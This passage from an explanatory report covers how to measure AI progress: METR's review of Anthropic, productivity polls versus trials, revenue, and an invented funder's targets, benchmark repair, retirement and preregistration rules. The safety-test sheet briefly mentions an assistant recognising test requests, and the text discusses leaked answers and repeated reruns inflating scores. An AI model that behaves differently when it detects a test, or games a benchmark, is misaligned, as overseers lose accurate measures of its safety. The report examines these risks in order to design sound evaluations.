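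METR could still publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Readers of the public report could not have found this error, which is a strong argument for outside reviews even when most of the evidence stays secret.

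METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration before seeing the data, so the result is unlikely to reflect what METR hoped to find. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. The review also took 11 weeks of work with a willing company, so it can't be a monthly indicator.

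### What people report and what trials measure

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect from AI. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

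The two figures may be closer than they look. If someone works 12 times as fast on 60% of a job and at the old speed on the rest, the whole job goes 2.2 times as fast. The employees may have been thinking mainly of the parts that AI speeds up.

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, each working on open-source software they had contributed to for years. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most developers chose the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

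The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they believed AI had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80, so they underestimated their time with AI by about a third. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce the 12-fold figure at Anthropic only to about eightfold, so this error alone can't explain the gap between the polls and METR's estimate.

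METR later repeated the trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The results suggest that the slowdown had disappeared, but both intervals include zero effect.

The follow-up probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. In its February progress report, METR (2026) also describes the difficulty of timing people who run several agents at once. If a developer starts three tasks together and finishes them all 90 minutes later, a timer on each task shows 90 minutes, although the developer spent an average of 30 minutes per task.

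A controlled trial is the best way to find out whether AI caused a change, but it takes months, as the biology trial described earlier did. The results also depend on who takes part, which tasks they submit and how well they know the tools. The 19% slowdown is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 affect developers who use them.

Surveys are much faster than experiments and can cover work that is difficult to study experimentally. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. The distinction matters because AI may help someone build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but the chart may be of so little value that they would not have made it without AI.

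In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such estimates difficult.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, rather than asking them for a multiple. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, the agents would multiply output by about 1.7 (1/0.6). The factor is lower if each additional person adds less than the last. The question was hypothetical and the answers came from another company, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to 12.

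### Economic outcomes

Revenue shows whether customers find AI worth paying for, which no test can measure. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Todd points out that this acceleration partly reflects a change in which company dominates the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies with revenues of 90 and 10 grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has accelerated.

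Prices also affect revenue. If a company halves its price and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by only 50%. Todd expects competition from open-source models to keep prices below the value customers receive. Revenue can also grow without any change in the model if a company secures more computing power or hires a better sales team.

Companies can report revenue every quarter, but AI's effects on national productivity and employment take years to appear, and by then customers will have used several generations of models. Interest rates, trade and other technologies also affect both. Governments can use productivity and employment figures to judge whether AI is changing the economy, but developers need other measures to decide whether next month's model is ready for release.

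## Setting targets, review dates and retirement rules

A funder can't wait years for productivity figures, and a benchmark may saturate before a grant ends. The funder can still set useful targets if it decides before the work starts how to measure progress, when to review the benchmarks and on what grounds to retire one.

The programme in this section is invented. In January 2027, a funder gives a team two years to build an AI assistant that uses a commercial model to help regional health agencies investigate disease outbreaks. In January 2029, the funder will decide whether to pay for the assistant in 40 agencies. The funder wants to know whether the assistant can analyse outbreak data, keep patients' details private and save staff time.

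### A target that good work would miss

The capability test, OutbreakTest, has 200 tasks from past outbreaks. In each task, the assistant uses case records and laboratory results to answer a question, such as which supplier's food made people ill. The assistant scores 60% at the start, and the funder expects it to gain one unit of log-odds a year. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, so the funder projects 80% after one year (log-odds of 1.41) and 92% after two (2.41). The funder rounds the 92% up to a target of 95%.

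At that rate, reaching 95% would take about two and a half years even if every task were sound. But faults in the records make 12 of the tasks (6%) unanswerable, so an assistant that solved all 188 sound tasks would score 94%. To score 95%, or 190 tasks, it would also have to match incorrect answers in the key on two of the faulty tasks, which would be better evidence of leaked answers than of skill.

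The faulty tasks also make progress harder to see. If the assistant improves on the sound tasks as fast as the funder hoped, it will score about 78% after one year and 87% after two, which is 8 points below the target. The last six months will add only 4 points, barely more than the standard error of 3.5 points.

### A target that survives a saturated test

The funder can fix this before the programme starts by removing the 12 faulty tasks. The baseline then becomes 120 correct answers out of 188, or 64%. In log-odds this is 0.57, with a standard error of 0.15.

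It also commissions a successor test straight away, with 200 tasks that are about 2 units harder. The evaluators run a range of weak and strong models on both tests to put them on one scale. An assistant that has improved by 2 units would score 93% on the old test but about 64% on the new one. Its progress over the last six months would add 12 points to its score on the new test, compared with 4 on the old one.

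The target becomes a gain of 1.5 to 2.5 units by December 2028. The funder needs to see at least 1.5 units. A gain above 2.5 would be surprisingly fast, so the evaluators would check for leaked answers before accepting it.

The funder also works out the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true gain that the tests would have an 80% chance of detecting. Suppose the baseline, the final score and the link between the two tests each have a standard error of 0.15. The standard error of the gain is √(3 × 0.15²), or 0.26 units, so the minimum detectable change is 2.8 × 0.26, or about 0.7. If the link's standard error is 0.4 because too few models took both tests, the minimum detectable change rises to about 1.3, and the funder should test more models before relying on the successor.

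The funder credits the team only with the assistant's lead over the bare commercial model, tested on the same day with the same budget.

### The three indicator sheets

The funder fills in a sheet for each indicator before the first official run. It will pay for the 40 agencies only if the assistant meets all three targets.

| | Capability | Safety | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant can trace an outbreak from agency data | The assistant almost never sends a patient's identity outside the agency | Staff finish an approved report sooner with the assistant |
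| Test and version | OutbreakTest 1.1 (188 tasks), then 2.0 (200 harder tasks) | PrivacyTrial 1.0, with 9,200 simulated requests about fictional patients | Randomised trial of 160 investigations in six agencies |
| Harness and budget | Harness 1.0, no web access, one attempt, $20 a task | The live system's tools and safeguards, including email; $1 a request | Staff's usual tools and one fixed version of the assistant; $50 a report |
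| Baseline | 0.57 log-odds, standard error 0.15 | 12 leaks in 3,000 requests (0.4%, 95% interval 0.2% to 0.7%) | 21 hours a report in 2026, standard error 1.2 hours |
| Target for December 2028 | A gain of 1.5 to 2.5 units | Fewer than 1 leak per 1,000 requests, with 95% confidence | 20% less time than reports without the assistant |
| Decision rule | Met at an estimated gain of 1.5 or more, after a leakage check if above 2.5 | Met with at most 4 leaks in 9,200 requests | Met if the 95% interval excludes zero saving; a second trial if it includes both zero and 20% |
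| Owner | A university testing group | An outside security firm | Outside statisticians |
| Review dates | July 2027, January 2028, July 2028 | July 2027, January 2028, July 2028 | January 2028, July 2028 |
| Retirement rule | Saturation, a failed audit or leakage | Requests stop resembling real ones, or the assistant recognises over 10% as tests | Over a fifth of staff refuse random assignment |

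The decision rules account for chance failures. A safety test of 4,750 requests with one permitted leak would support the same claim as a test of 9,200 requests with four. But an assistant that leaks once in 5,000 requests would fail the smaller test about a quarter of the time and the larger one 4% of the time.

The trial has a similar problem. If the funder required an estimated saving of at least 20%, it would reject half of the assistants that truly save 20%. Under the rule in the table, an assistant passes with any estimate above about 14%, assuming the time per report varies by about half its average. An assistant that truly saves 20% would then pass 80% of the time. A second trial would raise the chance of a false success from 2.5% to about 5%, which the funder accepts in advance.

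Requiring an assistant to meet all three targets is still strict. One that truly gains 2 units, leaks once in 5,000 requests and saves 20% of staff time would meet them all only about three times in four, if the errors are independent.

### What to check at each review

Tests can break during a programme even when nobody tampers with them. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. Its creators had checked the tasks before release using human reviewers, AI auditors and deliberate attempts to cheat, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. The audit led to repairs to 28 tasks, including 12 that had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.

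The team then ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, although the overall order hardly changed. Five tasks went from pass rates of 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the old grading had rejected valid solutions. Some developers could therefore have met a target 10 points above their baseline by waiting for the repairs. A longer time limit also closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4.

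At each review of OutbreakTest, the evaluators rerun a known correct solution to every task, which quickly exposes any that have broken. AI auditors can help find other faults, but people need to confirm them. Buchanan and colleagues used an AI workflow with a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. Those figures are consistent with the workflow flagging 35 tasks, 20 of which maintainers repaired, and missing another eight that they repaired.

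A benchmark's version number can hide how much a repair changes scores. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) recommends numbering benchmarks like software, with a major version for a change in the test's definition, a minor one for new items and a patch for fixes. But the Terminal-Bench repairs show that fixes alone can move a score by many points, so the evaluators should measure the baseline again after any repair.

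That may be impossible if the original commercial model is no longer available. *DeepFact* (2026), which describes a benchmark whose answers change over time, suggests rescoring saved outputs under a stated version of the benchmark. This works if only the answer key has changed, but not if the task has changed, because the saved outputs were responses to the old task.

### When to retire a test and who decides

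San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to retire a benchmark in whole or in part:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias
- a high rate of wrong answers in the key
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes in what words or labels mean

They deliberately set no numerical thresholds, so the funder has to choose its own. For OutbreakTest, it writes three triggers that an outsider could check:

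| Trigger | Evidence required | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The three best commercial models all score at least 95% on the sound tasks, and paired comparisons can't separate them | The evaluators run both tests for three months, then use only the successor |
| Failed audit | Two outside epidemiologists agree that over 5% of tasks are faulty | The evaluators repair or remove the tasks and measure the baseline again |
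| Leakage | Tasks appear online, a transcript shows copied answers, or scores fall on new equivalents by more than the error | The evaluators switch to the successor at once and mark the affected results as unreliable |

The saturation trigger doesn't apply to the safety test, because zero leaks is the goal and the funder still needs to know if a later version of the assistant starts leaking.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers an alternative to retirement. Its index automatically reduces a benchmark's weight as the benchmark stops separating the best models. This avoids arguments about retirement dates, but it can't replace the leakage trigger, because a leaked test may still separate models very well by giving higher scores to those exposed to the answers.

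The team should be free to report faults, since it works with the test every day, but it shouldn't decide whether to retire the test. Almost any test has some faulty items, and the team has a reason to look for those that lowered its score after a bad result, but not for those that raised it after a good one. Repairs based only on its complaints would raise the score. San Joaquin and colleagues describe the same incentive at AI companies, which gain little from retiring benchmarks that make their models look good.

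The funder isn't neutral either, because it may want to show its own donors a success. In the example, the owner of each test decides whether a trigger has occurred, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend a right of appeal with a named contact and a deadline, and a review board of independent experts. On appeal, the team could propose removing some tasks instead of dropping the whole test. Whatever the board decides, the funder publishes the old result next to the new one.

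### How incentives distort a target

Suppose the funder promises the team $1 million if OutbreakTest shows a gain of 1.5 units. If the assistant's true gain is one standard error below that, it has a 16% chance of passing on a single run and a 58% chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists unlimited reruns among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. It estimates that restricting on-demand runs makes this failure 70% less likely, based on expert judgment rather than measurement.

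The funder therefore allows one official run per review and publishes every result. It can also replace the single payment with one that rises steadily from nothing at 1 unit to $1 million at 2 units. An error of 0.1 units then changes the payment by $100,000 instead of possibly deciding whether the team is paid at all. But paying only for capability would still encourage the team to neglect privacy, so the funder pays no bonus unless the assistant also passes the safety test.

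A team can also mislead the funder by choosing which results to report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a group that runs three trials and publishes only the positive one. If the assistant in the invented programme had no effect, a team that compared 12 independent measures of staff performance would still have a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% significance level.

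Changing the measure after seeing the result has the same effect. Suppose the trial finds a time saving of 12%, with a 95% interval from 25% less time to 3% more. The team then notices that drafting time fell by 30%. It should publish that finding, because faster drafting could matter to the agencies. But the target was the time to an approved report, so the second trial that the funder planned is still needed.

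Preregistration, or recording the plan before seeing the results, makes later changes to the plan visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had preregistered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for stating the failure rates a safety test could detect and the decision criteria before the deployment decision.

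Preregistration doesn't fix a badly chosen test. A team can follow its plan to run 50 privacy trials and find no leaks, but the true leak rate could still be about 6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore has independent evaluators judge whether the design is strong enough for the claim.

### How far benchmarks follow the guidance

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. It lists 46 good practices, drawn from published research and interviews, for every stage except retirement, and scores 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each practice. A score of 10 means a benchmark partly follows the practice. The average scores were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor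 any measure of statistical uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results.

BetterBench doesn't score retirement, because nobody can assess how a benchmark will end while it is still in use. Later guidance partly fills this gap. San Joaquin and colleagues call for a retirement plan when a benchmark is created, and Akhtar and Reuel recommend setting revision and retirement rules at the design stage. NAAIMES (2026), the joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the choice of benchmarks but excludes the interpretation of results. A funder can therefore take a checklist from this guidance but has to write its own decision rules.

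Few benchmarks seem built to last. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 of them for longevity on a scale from 0 to 100. The safety benchmark AILuminate scored 75, the private version of ARC-AGI scored 52, and the rest scored 28 or lower. The scores depend on the team's judgement of each risk and heavily reward secrecy, and one of the researchers also worked on AILuminate. ARC-AGI-1 has since saturated despite its good score.

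*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey of reporting, combined public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so a funder will usually have no other result to check a developer's published score against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

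The documentation figure is probably too low, because software extracted much of the information and could have missed documents outside its sources. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a Manifund funding application for a preregistration tool, reports that the survey's preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The same caution applies to this claim, and the applicant benefits if preregistration looks rare. The survey also leaves most decisions made before a run to separate preregistration systems. Preregistration is probably rare, but an empty field doesn't prove that nobody does it.

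### Targets in exploratory research

Fixed targets can do harm when nobody yet knows which problem to solve. Suppose the team discovers after six months that agencies can already trace most outbreaks, but lose days merging case records from hospitals that use different formats. A target on OutbreakTest would then reward the team for continuing to work on the less useful problem. Targets also encourage safe projects, because a team that tries something unlikely to work will usually miss its target.

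*Rigor in AI* (2025) treats preregistration as necessary for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, but not for exploratory research, which looks for one. Too much detail can be a burden even in confirmatory work. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* argues that researchers who only want accurate predictions shouldn't have to choose the type of model in advance. Instead, it proposes questions for them to answer before training. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) tried a light template with practising researchers. Without the template, several of them might have misjudged their model's accuracy on new data. This small interview study used an example task, so it shows that the idea is workable but not how much it improves research.

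The funder can decide in advance how to judge exploratory work without specifying what the work should find. In the example, it reserves a fifth of the budget for exploration and names three outside reviewers before the programme starts. In January 2028 they will read a ten-page report and answer the same questions: what the team learned, which ideas it ruled out, and whether an agency or another research group would use the findings. Before discussing the work with the others, each reviewer recommends in writing whether the funder should continue, redirect or stop it, and the majority decides.

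Reviewers can still be wrong, or too kind to people they know, so the funder publishes their individual answers as well as the decision. If the reviewers conclude that merging records is the real problem, the funder can set a new capability target for the second year. It has to set that target before anyone runs the new test, and it keeps reporting the results of the old one.
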